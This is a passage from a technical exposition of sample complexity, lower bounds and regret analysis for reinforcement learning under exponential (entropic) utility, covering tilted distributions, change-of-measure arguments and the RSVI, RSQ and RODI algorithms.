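The estimator V̂ is also biased. The logarithm is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of log Ẑ is below log Z. Sadana, Delage and Georghiou (2024), in *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization*, conclude that the estimator understates the risk of an uncertain loss. For rewards, V̂ is too low on average when β is positive and too high when β is negative. With a single episode, V̂ equals the return, so its average is the expected return. As n grows, that average moves towards V. An agent with too little data therefore tends to act as if it were closer to risk-neutral than it is. In the jackpot example, V̂ averages about 0.25 after 2,500 episodes, against a true value of 0.69.

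Sadana and colleagues illustrate the bias with an insurer setting a premium. The losses follow a gamma distribution with a mean of 2.4, and the lowest premium the insurer will accept equals the certain loss it considers as bad as the random one. At β = −2, this premium is 3.27. The researchers drew samples of 50 to 500 losses, 10,000 times for each size, and found that even with 500 losses, the more risk-averse insurers set the premium well below its true value.

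The reason is the relative variance, which for this distribution is about 1.9 at β = −1, 44 at β = −1.5 and 200 million at β = −2, and becomes infinite just beyond β = −2.08. The exponential of a gamma variable has very heavy tails, even though the gamma distribution itself has moderate ones. The Bhatia–Davis bound does not apply to the insurer, because gamma losses have no upper limit. Bounded rewards at least guarantee that a finite number of episodes is enough.

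To correct the bias, Sadana and colleagues fit a distribution to the losses and simulate many data sets from it. They measure V̂'s typical error in these simulations and adjust the original estimate by that amount. Resampling the recorded losses works badly because it can't produce a loss larger than the largest recorded. They therefore fit a mixture of normal distributions, which can produce larger losses, and take the tail into account when choosing the fit.

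This helps when losses have a smooth tail whose shape is visible in the ordinary data. In a Markov decision process, the other returns may contain no information about a rare jackpot. The bias is also only a small part of the error. It is roughly the relative variance divided by 2n|β|, so when n is large enough for an accuracy of 0.1 at β = 1, the bias is only 0.005. The rest of the error comes from random variation in the number of jackpots in the sample, which no bias correction can remove.

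### Two inequalities and a factor of exp(|β|G)

The proof of an (ε, δ)-PAC guarantee relies on concentration inequalities, which bound the chance that a sample average is far from its expectation. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the terms:

P(|Ẑ − Z| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²/(M − m)²).

An error of ε in V corresponds to t ≈ |β|εZ, which gives

n ≈ (M − m)² log(2/δ) / (2(βε)²Z²).

But Z is unknown, so Mortensen and Talebi replace it with m, the smallest value it could have. The ratio (M − m)²/m² is (exp(|β|G) − 1)², so the sample size grows as exp(2|β|G), with twice the exponent of the Bhatia–Davis calculation.

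They work with a discounted problem and a simulator, where each sample is a next state s′ instead of a whole episode. The calculation is the same, with the value V(s′) in place of R and the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) in place of G. Their bound, first published in 2025, grows as exp(2|β|/(1−γ)).

This argument combines the largest possible variance with the smallest possible mean, which cannot occur together. The variance of exp(βR) reaches its maximum, (M − m)²/4, only if half of the probability is at each end of the range, and then Z is about M/2. If Z is close to m, nearly every sample is also close to m, and the variance is far below its maximum. Combining the two extremes makes the worst-case sample size too large by a factor of exactly exp(|β|G). The table gives the number of episodes for G = 10 and ε = 0.1, without the factor for confidence.

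| Size of β | Probability of the worst rare outcome | Episodes, from the relative variance | Episodes, from the range alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 2,700 | 7,400 |
| 0.5 | 0.0067 | 15,000 | 2.2 million |
| 1 | 0.000045 | 550,000 | 12 billion |
| 2 | 0.000000002 | 3 billion | 1.5 × 10^18 |

Bernstein's inequality uses the variance as well as the range. With probability at least 1 − δ,

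|Ẑ − Z| ≤ √(2Var(Y) log(2/δ)/n) + 2(M − m) log(2/δ)/(3n).

After division by Z, the square root contains the relative variance, which is at most sinh²(|β|G/2). The last term shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n, but it contains (M − m)/Z, which can be as large as exp(|β|G) − 1. Making this term small therefore takes a number of samples proportional to exp(|β|G)/(|β|ε). The exponent is the same as before, but the number grows more slowly as ε shrinks. For the jackpot example with 95% confidence, Bernstein's inequality gives a sample size of about 5 million episodes, and Hoeffding's gives about 90 billion.

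Bahrami and colleagues analysed Mortensen and Talebi's algorithm using Bernstein's inequality and the Bhatia–Davis bound, and obtained exp(|β|/(1−γ)). They also had to justify the approximation log(1 + η) ≈ η, which is poor if the sample has missed an important outcome. They first require enough samples to keep η between −½ and ½, where |log(1 + η)| is at most 2|η|. In their proof, this step alone takes a number of samples proportional to exp(|β|/(1−γ)), whatever the value of ε.

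Essakine and Vernade traced the doubled exponent to the same kind of loose bound and removed the doubling for agents that learn by playing whole episodes. A sharper inequality saves samples without making V̂ more accurate. An algorithm with a guarantee must keep collecting data until its bound shows that the answer is good enough, which can happen long after the answer became good enough, and a sharper inequality lets it stop sooner.

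### The tilted distribution

Some episodes affect V̂ far more than others. If the agent adds one more episode with return r to a large sample, V̂ changes by about

(exp(βr)/Z − 1)/(βn).

In the jackpot example with 550,000 episodes, one more win raises V̂ by 0.02, while one more zero lowers it by less than a millionth. Each episode is weighted by exp(βr)/Z, which is 11,013 for a win and ½ for a zero.

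Multiplying the probability of every trajectory by its weight gives a new distribution, because the weights average to 1. This is the tilted distribution P_β:

P_β(trajectory) = P(trajectory) × exp(βR)/Z.

Under the tilted distribution, the jackpot has probability 0.000045 × 11,013 = ½. The worst case for estimation is always like this, with half of the average coming from an outcome the agent almost never sees.

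Essakine and Vernade describe the tilted distribution as the behaviour of the same policy in an altered decision process. The altered process multiplies the probability of moving to each next state s′ by Z_{h+1}(s′), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. This makes good next states more likely if β is positive and bad ones more likely if β is negative. In the two-day example, travelling gave the worker an even chance of finding a rich site (Z ≈ 0.007) or a poor one (Z ≈ 0.368). The tilted probability of the poor site is 0.368/(0.007 + 0.368), or about 98%.

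The tilted distribution also explains why the objective is called entropic. For any distribution Q over trajectories, KL(Q‖P) is the average under Q of log(Q/P), and it has the alternative name relative entropy. Writing out the definition with P_β in place of P gives

KL(Q‖P_β) = KL(Q‖P) − βE_Q[R] + log Z.

The left-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only when Q = P_β. Since log Z = βV, it follows for positive β that

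V = max over Q of { E_Q[R] − (1/β) KL(Q‖P) }.

For negative β, dividing by β reverses the inequality, so the maximum becomes a minimum and we get the earlier formula for an imaginary opponent. In both cases the best choice of Q is P_β. The opponent who lowered the chance of winning from 50% to 27% was using the tilted distribution for β = −0.1. In the jackpot example, the best Q gives the jackpot a 50% chance, which raises the expected return to 5. Subtracting the relative entropy of 4.31 leaves V = 0.69.

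Relative entropy determines the value, but the number of samples depends on a different measure of distance, the χ² divergence. This is the average under P of (P_β/P − 1)². The ratio P_β/P is the weight exp(βR)/Z, which has mean 1, so the average is simply the variance of the weight:

χ²(P_β‖P) = Var(exp(βR)) / E[exp(βR)]².

The right-hand side is the relative variance. Essakine and Vernade use this identity to interpret their sample bound as reflecting the agent's need to learn about the tilted distribution from data drawn from the actual one. Statisticians call this importance sampling, and a standard rule of thumb is that n weighted samples are equivalent to about n/(1 + χ²) samples drawn directly from the tilted distribution. By this rule, the 550,000 episodes in the jackpot example are equivalent to about 100 direct ones.

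Relative entropy can be much smaller than χ² because, under P_β, it is the average logarithm of the weight, while χ² is the average weight minus 1. In the jackpot example, relative entropy is 4.31 and χ² is 5,506. A change of probabilities that has a moderate effect on the value can therefore make the value require a huge number of samples to estimate. When β is small, this difficulty disappears because χ² is approximately β²Var(R), so n ≈ χ²/(βε)² becomes the usual Var(R)/ε².

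### Why G_max is the natural scale

The worst-case relative variance depends only on |β|G, where G is the largest return that can occur, and not on the number of steps H. A learning agent doesn't know in advance which policies it will have to evaluate, so Essakine and Vernade use the maximal achievable return, G_max, to cover all of them. In the earlier hundred-step game, G_max is 1, so the relative variance at β = 1 is at most sinh²(½) ≈ 0.27. Using H = 100 in place of G_max would give a bound of about 7 × 10^42.

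A bound based on G_max can be too pessimistic, because a guaranteed part of the return doesn't affect the relative variance of exp(βR). It multiplies the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor. If each of a hundred steps gives a reward between 0.9 and 1, G_max can be 100, but every return lies between 90 and 100. At β = 1, the Bhatia–Davis bound on the relative variance is then 5,506, the same as for a task with returns between 0 and 10.

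## How many samples must any learning algorithm use?

A lower bound on sample complexity applies to every algorithm. To prove one, researchers look for two problems that produce nearly the same data but require different answers. An algorithm with too little data can't distinguish them, so any output it gives will be wrong for at least one. Under exponential utility, the number of episodes needed to distinguish two such problems can grow as exp(|β|G), where G is the largest possible return.

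### Two slot machines

Slot machine A never pays and is worth 0. Slot machine B is the earlier jackpot example, which pays 10 with probability about exp(−10) and is worth 0.69 at β = 1. The agent plays one of the machines n times without knowing which. It must then estimate that machine's value to within 0.3, and be right at least 95% of the time on either machine.

On machine A the agent sees n zeros, and it must answer with a number near 0 at least 95% of the time. On machine B it also sees n zeros with probability (1 − exp(−10))^n. When that happens, it has the same information as on A, so it again answers near 0 at least 95% of the time, which is wrong on B. Its chance of error on B is therefore at least 0.95 × (1 − exp(−10))^n, and keeping this below 0.05 takes about 65,000 plays. This holds however the agent turns data into an answer, so no estimator can do better.

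This comparison doesn't show how the number of plays depends on the accuracy ε, because the two values are far apart. For that, we need two machines that both pay out now and then, at slightly different rates. Let a machine pay G with probability p and otherwise nothing, so that

Z = 1 + p(exp(βG) − 1).

Take β above 0 and p = exp(−βG). If βG is large, Z is about 2. Raising p by a small amount Δ adds about Δ exp(βG) to Z, which raises V by about Δ exp(βG)/(2β). To change V by ε, we therefore need

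Δ ≈ 2βε exp(−βG).

The KL divergence between the two machines measures how much each play helps to tell them apart. For success probabilities p and p + Δ it is about Δ²/(2p(1−p)), which here gives

KL ≈ (2βε exp(−βG))² / (2 exp(−βG)) = 2β²ε² exp(−βG).

Telling the machines apart with error probability δ takes about log(1/δ)/KL plays, or

n ≈ exp(βG) log(1/δ) / (2β²ε²).

The number of plays needed to detect the change in p is proportional to the variance of a single play divided by the square of the change. The variance and the change are both proportional to exp(−βG), so the number of plays grows as exp(βG). For any other p, the same steps give n ≈ 2 log(1/δ)/(βε)² times the relative variance of exp(βR). This relative variance is what makes the ordinary sample average slow, and it therefore limits every other method too.

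For β below 0, the algebra is the same with rare failures in place of jackpots.

### The change-of-measure argument

The step from KL to a number of plays uses a technique called change of measure, which converts probabilities in one problem into probabilities in another. Let L be the probability of the observed data in problem B divided by its probability in problem A. For any event E that depends only on the data,

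P_B(E) = E_A[L × 1_E],

where 1_E is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. The logarithm of L is a sum with one term per sample, and the average of each term in problem A is −KL. After n samples, L is therefore typically around exp(−n × KL). Now let E be the event that the algorithm gives the answer that suits A. It is nearly certain in A, so its probability in B is at least roughly exp(−n × KL). If that answer is wrong for B, the guarantee allows it a probability of at most δ, so n must be at least about log(1/δ)/KL.

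Real algorithms choose what to sample next and when to stop, so n is itself random. Emilie Kaufmann, Olivier Cappé and Aurélien Garivier proved an exact inequality in 2016 that covers this case. With a single machine, it reads

E_A[n] × KL ≥ d(P_A(E), P_B(E)),

where d(x, y) is the divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities x and y. For x = 0.95 and y = 0.05, d is 2.65.

No answer can be within ε of both values if they are more than 2ε apart. Replacing ε by 2ε in the formula for n divides the number of plays by four. With β = 1, G = 10 and ε = 0.1, the jackpot probability has to rise from 4.5 to 6.6 in 100,000, and the inequality requires about 770,000 plays on average. That many plays would produce an average of about 35 jackpots on one machine and 50 on the other. The plain sample average reaches the same accuracy and confidence with about 2.2 million plays, so a better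 estimator could reduce the number of plays by at most a factor of three.

### A lower bound on regret

Fei and colleagues gave the first regret analysis for exponential utility, including a lower bound. If K, the number of episodes, and |β|(H−1) are large enough, every algorithm has a regret on some problem of at least the order of

(exp(|β|(H−1)/2) − 1)/|β| × √K.

The lower bound comes from a problem that reduces to a bandit, in which the agent makes a single choice between actions with unknown payoffs. The bound therefore does not grow with S or A. An earlier preprint by Fei and colleagues stated a bound that was larger by a factor of about √(H log(KH)) and had H instead of H − 1 in the exponent.

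The exponent in the regret is half the exponent for the slot machines, but the difficulty is the same. Dividing the regret by K gives an average loss per episode of about exp(|β|H/2)/(|β|√K), which falls below ε only when K reaches about exp(|β|H)/(βε)².

Since V always lies between 0 and H, an agent that never learns anything has regret of at most KH. The lower bound cannot exceed that, so it can only apply once K is at least of order exp(|β|H)/(βH)². Ignoring constants, this is about a million episodes for |β| = 1 and H = 20. Until then, an agent may lose a constant amount in every episode, which makes its regret grow in proportion to K instead of √K.

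### A simulator does not remove the exponential

Mortensen and Talebi proved that the exponential remains even when the agent has a simulator, for discounted problems with the recursive criterion.

Their hard problem has two absorbing states, which the process can never leave. The good one pays 1 at every step for ever, and the bad one pays nothing. In each of the other S − 2 states, every action pays nothing and leads to the good state with some probability q and to the bad state otherwise. Nothing is random after that transition, so the value of the action has a closed form:

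Q = γ × (1/β) log(q exp(β/(1−γ)) + 1 − q).

Apart from the factor γ, this is the value of a slot machine with a jackpot of 1/(1−γ). Mortensen and Talebi set the success probability for risk-seeking agents and the failure probability for risk-averse ones near exp(−|β|/(1−γ)).

They considered two tasks. In value learning, the algorithm must estimate Q to within ε for every state and action. Each pair is a separate machine, and samples from one carry no information about another, so the algorithm has to sample nearly all of them many times. It needs at least of the order of

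(SAγ²/ε²) × (exp(|β|/(1−γ)) − 3)/β² × log(SA/δ)

calls to the simulator.

In policy learning, the algorithm only has to output good actions, and rough value estimates might be enough for that. To rule this out, Mortensen and Talebi gave each state one extra action whose success probability, p + α, is given to the algorithm. Every other action succeeds with probability p, except that one may succeed with probability p + 2α. The known action is optimal if no such exception exists and more than ε worse than optimal if one does, so the algorithm must test all the others. The bound is the same as for value learning, but with log(S/δ) in place of log(SA/δ), because the algorithm must get S decisions right instead of SA values.

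For γ = 0.9, |β| = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, with 12 states and 2 actions, the policy bound is about 2 million calls, or 200,000 for each of the ten unknown actions. The slot-machine formula, with values 2ε apart, gives about 80 million calls for each action, so the theorem's constants are far from tight.

The proof adapts a 2013 proof for the expected return by Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar, Rémi Munos and Hilbert Kappen. It bounds the likelihood ratio L directly instead of using the inequality of Kaufmann and colleagues. Mortensen and Talebi corrected an error in one of the 2013 proof's lemmas and extended that lemma to success probabilities below one half, because successes are rare in the risk-seeking case.

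### A hard problem for agents that play whole episodes

Essakine and Vernade proved the first lower bound for best policy identification when the agent can only play episodes. They adapted a problem that Omar Darwiche Domingues and colleagues designed in 2021 for the expected return. In a small version with S = 10, A = 2 and H = 30, an episode goes as follows.

1. The agent starts in a waiting state. One action keeps it there, and the other sends it to the root of a tree. It can leave at any step from 1 to 10, and at step 10 it has to leave.
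2. The tree has seven states, four of which are leaves. At each branching, the agent's action determines which branch it takes, so it can reach any leaf it wants.
3. At the leaf, the agent picks one of two actions. A random transition then takes it to a good absorbing state or a bad one.
4. The good state pays 1 per step from step 14 to step 30, and the bad state pays nothing. The return is therefore either 17 or 0.

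Even if the agent departs as late as possible, it reaches an absorbing state at step 14, so it loses nothing by waiting. It effectively chooses only a departure time, a leaf and a final action, which gives 10 × 4 × 2 = 80 possible triples. In general the number of triples is proportional to SAH, because the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, and an action that fails at step 8 could be the right one at step 9.

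In the baseline problem, every triple leads to the good state with the same probability, which is exp(−|β|G_max)/2 for positive β. Each triple also has its own variant, in which that "special" triple alone has a slightly higher probability. Essakine and Vernade chose the increase so that any policy that uses the special triple in at most half of its episodes is at least ε worse than the best policy. With β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, an ordinary triple leads to the good state with probability 1.02 in 10,000, and the special triple does so with probability 1.35 in 10,000.

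The proof counts how often the algorithm tries each triple in the baseline problem, where all policies are equally good and any output is acceptable. A policy favours a triple if it uses that triple in more than half of its episodes, so it can favour at most one. The probabilities that the output favours each triple therefore add up to at most 1, and most of the 80 probabilities are tiny. In the variant where a given triple is special, the output must favour that triple with probability at least 1 − δ. By the change-of-measure inequality, the algorithm can behave this differently in the two problems only if it tries the triple about log(1/δ)/KL times in the baseline problem. The algorithm tries exactly one triple per episode, so the total number of episodes is the sum of these counts over all the triples.

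In the small version, this argument requires about 27 million episodes on average for δ = 0.05. They are all spent in a problem where no choice is better than any other, because the algorithm can't know that without checking. The general theorem is

E[τ] ≥ (1/1650) × SAH × (exp(x) − 1)²/exp(x) × exp(2 min(β,0) ε)/(exp(|β|ε) − 1)² × log(1/δ), with x = |β|G_max,

where τ is the number of episodes. For small ε and large x, this simplifies to about

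SAH × exp(|β|G_max) log(1/δ) / (1650 β²ε²).

The factor (exp(x) − 1)²/exp(x) equals 4 sinh²(x/2), which is four times the largest possible relative variance. With its general constant, the theorem gives a lower bound of only about 2 million episodes for the small version.

Essakine and Vernade derived a regret bound from this theorem. Suppose an algorithm had a very small regret after K episodes. One could then pick one of its K policies at random and output it. On average that policy would be very close to optimal, so by Markov's inequality it would be within ε of the optimum with high probability. This would solve the identification problem in fewer episodes than the theorem allows. For K of at least 2 exp(|β|G_max) SAH, the regret on some problem is therefore at least a constant times

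(1/|β|) × √(SAHK × (exp(x) − 1)²/exp(x)).

This bound grows with the numbers of states and actions, unlike the bound of Fei and colleagues. It applies after about 6 million episodes in the small version with β = 0.5.

### What the bound says about the horizon

Essakine and Vernade state their results in terms of G_max, which is smaller than the horizon H in their proof. The agent can wait for up to a third of the episode, and crossing the tree takes d steps, which they assume is at most another third. The good state gives reward only in the remaining steps, so G_max is between H/3 and 2H/3. In terms of H, the lower bound therefore grows at most as exp(2|β|H/3), not as exp(|β|H).

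The exponent in the 2026 regret bound is |β|G_max/2, which is less than |β|H/3 and therefore smaller than the |β|(H−1)/2 of Fei and colleagues. The 2026 bound improves the dependence on S, A and G_max, but with these choices it is weaker in H.

Most of this loss comes from the long waiting time, which Essakine and Vernade chose to get the factor H. Their argument also works with a shorter wait, which gives fewer triples but a larger G_max. The table shows the trade-off for the small version with β = 0.5.

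| Last step for leaving | Triples | G_max | Triples × exp(G_max/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 17 | 0.39 million |
| 5 | 40 | 22 | 2.4 million |
| 2 | 16 | 25 | 4.3 million |
| 1 | 8 | 26 | 3.5 million |

The lower bound is proportional to the last column, so a wait of 2 steps makes it about eleven times larger. In general, the best wait is about 1/|β| steps, provided this is between 1 and H/3. The bound then grows as exp(|β|(H − d)), but its leading factor drops from H to 1/|β|. When the tree is shallow, the number of samples must therefore grow exponentially with an exponent close to |β|H, although this construction does not give both that exponent and the full factor of H.

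The result in terms of G_max does not have this problem. Lowering the reward in the good state below 1 reduces G_max and leaves the rest of the argument unchanged. So there are hard problems with long horizons and small G_max, and for them the lower bound grows as exp(|β|G_max).

### Coarse accuracy and small β

All these theorems hold only when ε is small enough. The policy bound of Mortensen and Talebi covers ε up to about γ/(50|β|), which is 0.018 for γ = 0.9 and |β| = 1. Essakine and Vernade allow |β|ε up to about 0.21 for positive β and 0.095 for negative β, if |β|H is at least log 2. The theorems need these limits to keep the altered probabilities between 0 and 1.

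The number of plays still grows exponentially when a larger error is acceptable, as in the example of the machine that never pays. The other machine is worth 2ε if its jackpot probability is (exp(2βε) − 1)/(exp(βG) − 1), and the agent has to play it enough times to expect a few jackpots. The number of plays therefore grows roughly as exp(β(G − 2ε)). With β = 1 and G = 10, even an accuracy of ε = 1 takes about 10,000 plays, whereas estimating an ordinary mean to the same accuracy takes about 100 in the worst case.

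Small β causes a different problem. The bounds of Mortensen and Talebi contain exp(|β|/(1−γ)) − 3, which is zero or negative when |β| is at most (1−γ) log 3. They then say nothing, although learning obviously still takes samples. For γ = 0.99, this happens when |β| is below about 0.011. The 3 comes from a simplification at the end of the proof, where the exact expression, with y = |β|/(1−γ), is

(exp(y) − 1)³/exp(2y) = exp(y) − 3 + 3exp(−y) − exp(−2y).

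This is always positive, but it shrinks as y³, so the bound still goes to zero with β after division by β². This happens because the success probability chosen for a risk-seeking agent is exp(−y), which approaches 1 as β approaches 0, and a machine that nearly always pays is easy to evaluate. Without risk sensitivity, the hardest machine to evaluate is one that pays with probability 1/2.

Essakine and Vernade use half that probability, exp(−|β|G_max)/2, which does approach one half. Their factor (exp(x) − 1)²/exp(x) approaches x² = β²G_max², the β² cancels, and the bound becomes

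SAH × G_max² log(1/δ)/ε², up to a constant.

Since G_max is proportional to H in their problem, this is of order SAH³ log(1/δ)/ε², the standard lower bound for the expected return when transitions can change from step to step.

Halving the probability in Mortensen and Talebi's problem would give a lower bound of SA/(ε²(1−γ)²) as β approaches 0. This is still smaller by a factor of 1/(1−γ) than the bound Azar and colleagues proved for the expected return. Azar and colleagues used a more complicated hard problem, which Mortensen and Talebi could not use because its optimal value has no closed form under exponential utility.

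## How should the agent explore, and what regret can it achieve?

An agent that learns by playing whole episodes has to choose actions before it knows which ones are good. If it always takes the action with the best estimate, it can abandon a good action after a few unlucky tries. The usual remedy is optimism in the face of uncertainty. The agent adds a bonus to each action's estimated value, with a larger bonus for actions it has rarely tried, and takes the action with the highest total. That action is either good or rarely tried, and trying it in the second case improves a poor estimate.

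Optimism also gives a simple way to bound regret. Let V^k be the agent's optimistic value of the start state in episode k, and let π^k be the policy it plays. If the bonuses are large enough, V^k is at least V*, so the loss in that episode satisfies

V* − V^{π^k} ≤ V^k − V^{π^k}.

The right-hand side is the amount by which the agent overestimates its own policy. Most of it comes from the bonuses of the actions the policy takes. A typical bonus shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of visits to the action. The sum 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√K is about 2√K, which is why these regret bounds grow with √K. The factor in front of √K depends on the size of the bonuses and on how much errors at later steps grow as they carry back to the start. Under exponential utility, both the bonuses and this growth can be exponentially large.

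### Why the bonus changes sign

An agent with exponential utility estimates Z = exp(βV) by averaging, so it is natural to apply the bonus to Z. The agent adds the bonus when β is positive and subtracts it when β is negative, since a negative β makes Z fall as V rises.

Suppose β = −1, the average of exp(−R) for some action is 0.5, and the bonus is 0.1. Without the bonus, V is 0.69. Subtracting the bonus gives Z = 0.4 and raises V to 0.92. Adding the bonus would lower V to 0.51, so the agent would avoid the actions it knows least about.

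When β is negative, subtracting the bonus early in learning can make the estimate of Z negative, and a negative number has no real logarithm. The agent therefore never lets the estimate fall below exp(β(H−h+1)), the value of Z at step h if every remaining reward is 1. When β is positive, the same expression is an upper limit on the estimate.

A risk-averse agent that explores this way is cautious about random outcomes but optimistic about anything it hasn't tried. While it learns, it can run into disasters that its final policy would avoid. The regret includes these losses, but the algorithm does nothing to prevent them.

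### The first algorithms: RSVI and RSQ

In 2020, Fei and colleagues turned this idea into two algorithms, Risk-Sensitive Value Iteration (RSVI) and Risk-Sensitive Q-learning (RSQ). Before each episode, RSVI works backwards from the last step, using all past data. For every action that the agent has tried N times in state s at step h, it computes

w = average of exp(β[r + V_{h+1}(s′)]) over the N visits,

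b = c |exp(βH) − 1| √(S log(2SAT/δ)/N).

Here c is a constant and T = KH is the total number of steps in K episodes. The optimistic value Q_h(s,a) is (1/β) log(w + b) for positive β and (1/β) log(w − b) for negative β, within the limits above. An action the agent has never tried keeps the highest possible value, H−h+1.

RSQ doesn't store past data. It updates one value after each step, and on the t-th visit to an action it computes

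w = (1 − α_t) exp(βQ_h(s,a)) + α_t exp(β[r + V_{h+1}(s′)]), with α_t = (H+1)/(H+t).

It then adds or subtracts a bonus with the same multiplier |exp(βH) − 1|. For H = 10, the hundredth visit gets a weight of 0.1, ten times its weight in a plain average. Recent visits should get more weight because the early ones used poor estimates of V_{h+1}.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the regret of RSVI is at most

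(exp(3|β|H²) − 1)/(|β|H²) × H²S√(AK).

The bound for RSQ has the same exponential factor, multiplied by H²√(HSAK). As β approaches 0, the factor approaches 3, which leaves a standard bound for the expected return. But the factor can be enormous even for an agent that cares little about risk. With |β| = 0.1 and H = 10, the product |β|H is only 1, but the factor is about 10^12. With 10 states and 2 actions, the bound for RSVI falls below KH, the maximum regret of an agent that learns nothing, only after about 10^28 episodes.

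The proof by Fei and colleagues gives H² + 2H in the exponent, which they rounded up to 3H². Without the rounding, the factor in the example would be about 100,000. The main problem is the H² term, which is in the exponent with or without the rounding.

### How errors compound from step to step

The H² comes from converting between V and Z at every step. The Bellman update exponentiates the values for step h+1, averages them and takes a logarithm. Suppose β is positive and those values are slightly too high. The exponential multiplies a small error by up to β exp(βH), when the value is close to H. The logarithm then multiplies the error by 1/(βZ), which is largest when Z is 1. The 2020 analysis combined these two worst cases, so an error could grow by a factor of exp(βH) at each step and exp(βH²) over H steps.

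The true growth is much smaller. For a fixed policy, an error at the next state s′ matters in proportion to the ratio Z_{h+1}(s′)/E[Z_{h+1}]. This ratio can be large at any single step. But the Bellman equation gives E[Z_{h+1}] = exp(−βr_h)Z_h(s_h), so when we multiply the ratios along a trajectory, each numerator cancels against the next denominator:

Z_2(s_2)/(exp(−βr_1)Z_1(s_1)) × Z_3(s_3)/(exp(−βr_2)Z_2(s_2)) × … = exp(βR)/Z_1(s_1).

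The product of the ratios across steps is the trajectory's weight in the tilted distribution, and it never exceeds exp(|β|H). A large ratio at one step therefore limits the ratios at the others. Bounding each ratio separately does not use this constraint.

### The repair: staying on the exponential scale

Fei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Exponential Bellman Equation and Improved Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, removed the H² by measuring errors in Z and converting to V only once, at the start state. Let Δ_h be the difference between the optimistic Z and the true Z of the agent's policy at step h. For positive β,

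Δ_h ≤ exp(βr_h)Δ_{h+1} + 2b_h + noise,

where the noise averages to zero. An error now grows by exp(βr_h) per step, which is at most exp(β). Unrolling the recursion gives

Δ_1 ≤ sum over h of exp(β(r_1 + … + r_{h−1})) × (2b_h + noise).

Since Z is at least 1 for positive β, an error of Δ_1 in Z causes an error of at most Δ_1/β in V.

This analysis is not enough if the bonus stays the same. The old bonus has the multiplier exp(βH) − 1 at every step, and the weight in front of it can reach exp(β(h−1)), so the product can be close to exp(2βH). But at step h the agent has only H−h+1 rewards left to collect, so Z lies between 1 and exp(β(H−h+1)). A smaller bonus is therefore sufficient:

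b_h = c |exp(β(H−h+1)) − 1| √(S log(HSAK/δ)/N).

Fei and colleagues call this the doubly decaying bonus, because it shrinks both with the number of visits and with the number of remaining steps. The weight and the new multiplier fit together exactly:

exp(β(h−1)) × (exp(β(H−h+1)) − 1) = exp(βH) − exp(β(h−1)).

This multiplier is always below exp(βH). For β = 1 and H = 10, it falls from 22,025 at the first step to 1.7 at the last. Before division by √N, the last step alone could contribute 180 million to the sum with the old bonus, but it contributes at most 14,000 with the new one. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't need such a bonus because its range of values shrinks only from H to 1, so a constant multiplier wastes little.

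A risk-averse agent (β < 0) gets the same bound, but almost all of the improvement comes from the analysis rather than the new bonus. With β = −1, the multiplier is 0.99995 at the first step and 0.63 at the last, so the old and new bonuses are nearly the same. Errors in Z don't grow as they propagate back to the first step, because exp(βr_h) is at most 1. The exponential factor appears only in the final conversion from Z to V, where Z can be as small as exp(−|β|H), so a tiny error in Z can cause a large error in V.

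The revised algorithms are RSVI2 and RSQ2. For RSVI2, the regret is at most of order

(exp(|β|H) − 1)/(|β|H) × H²S√(AK).

In the example with |β| = 0.1 and H = 10, the exponential factor falls from 10^12 to 1.7, and the bound drops below KH after about 59,000 episodes. The new factor is at most 1.72 whenever |β| is at most 1/H. Under the 2020 bounds, keeping the factor small required |β| of about 1/H², which makes the agent almost risk-neutral on long tasks.

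The published regret bound for RSQ2 looks too small, because as β approaches 0 it is smaller by a factor of H than the known bound for the ordinary Q-learning method that RSQ2 generalises. The proof appears to omit a sum over the H steps. Restoring the sum gives a bound of H²√(HSAK) times the new exponential factor, and later work quotes this version.

### Optimism about the whole distribution

Instead of adding a bonus to a number, an agent can be optimistic about the entire distribution of the return. Liang and Luo (2022), in *Bridging Distributional and Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Provable Regret Bounds*, developed this approach in a family of algorithms called RODI (Risk-sensitive Optimistic Distribution Iteration). For each action, the agent estimates the probability F(x) that the return will be at most x. It then lowers this curve by an amount c wherever it can:

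F_optimistic(x) = max(F(x) − c, 0), for x below the largest possible return.

In effect, the agent moves a total probability of c from the worst outcomes to the best one. No other distribution within c of the estimate has a higher value. The agent sets c to √(2S log(SAT/δ)/N), which is large enough to cover the error in its estimated transition probabilities.

The shift needs no change of sign, since making good outcomes more likely raises V for every β. Suppose an action gave a reward of 10 in half of its trials and 0 in the other half, and c = 0.1. The optimistic agent acts as if the reward were 10 with probability 0.6. This raises V from 9.31 to 9.49 at β = 1, and from 0.69 to 0.92 at β = −1. The change at β = −1 is the same as in the earlier example, where the agent subtracted 0.1 from Z. In general, the shift changes Z by at most c|exp(β(H−h+1)) − 1|, so the multiplier of the doubly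 decaying bonus appears automatically. The regret bound is the same as for RSVI2.

Storing whole distributions is expensive. Each step backwards can multiply the number of possible returns by S, so with 10 states and 10 steps, the distribution at the start may contain a billion different values. Liang and Luo avoid this by replacing each distribution with a lottery between the lowest possible return, 0, and the highest, H−h+1. They choose the chance of winning, q, so that the entropic value stays the same. For a sure return x,

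q = (exp(βx) − 1)/(exp(β(H−h+1)) − 1).

With ten steps left, an agent with β = −1 values a certain return of 4 as much as a 98% chance of 10 and otherwise 0. An agent with β = 1 values it as much as a 0.24% chance of 10. Replacing the certain return with the equivalent gamble keeps everything the agent needs, because Z is linear in the probabilities.

But q is just Z rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, so the agent again stores one number per action. If it applies the shift after this replacement, adding c to q is the same as adding c(exp(β(H−h+1)) − 1) to Z, and the algorithm is RSVI2 up to constants and logarithms. Applying the shift before the replacement gives a slightly smaller bonus.

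Another version, RODI-MB, is optimistic in that it raises the estimated probability of moving to the most valuable next state. It always chooses the same actions as ROVI, a form of value iteration that doesn't use return distributions. For exponential utility, the distributional view explains where the bonus comes from and yields some variants of it, but it doesn't improve the regret bound's dependence on β, H, S or A.

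### Using the observed variance

All of these bonuses depend on the range of Z and ignore how much the data actually vary. Hu and Leung (2023), in *A Tighter Problem-Dependent Regret Bound for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use the variance as well. They adapt UCB-Advantage, an algorithm for the expected return, which splits the quantity to be averaged into two parts:

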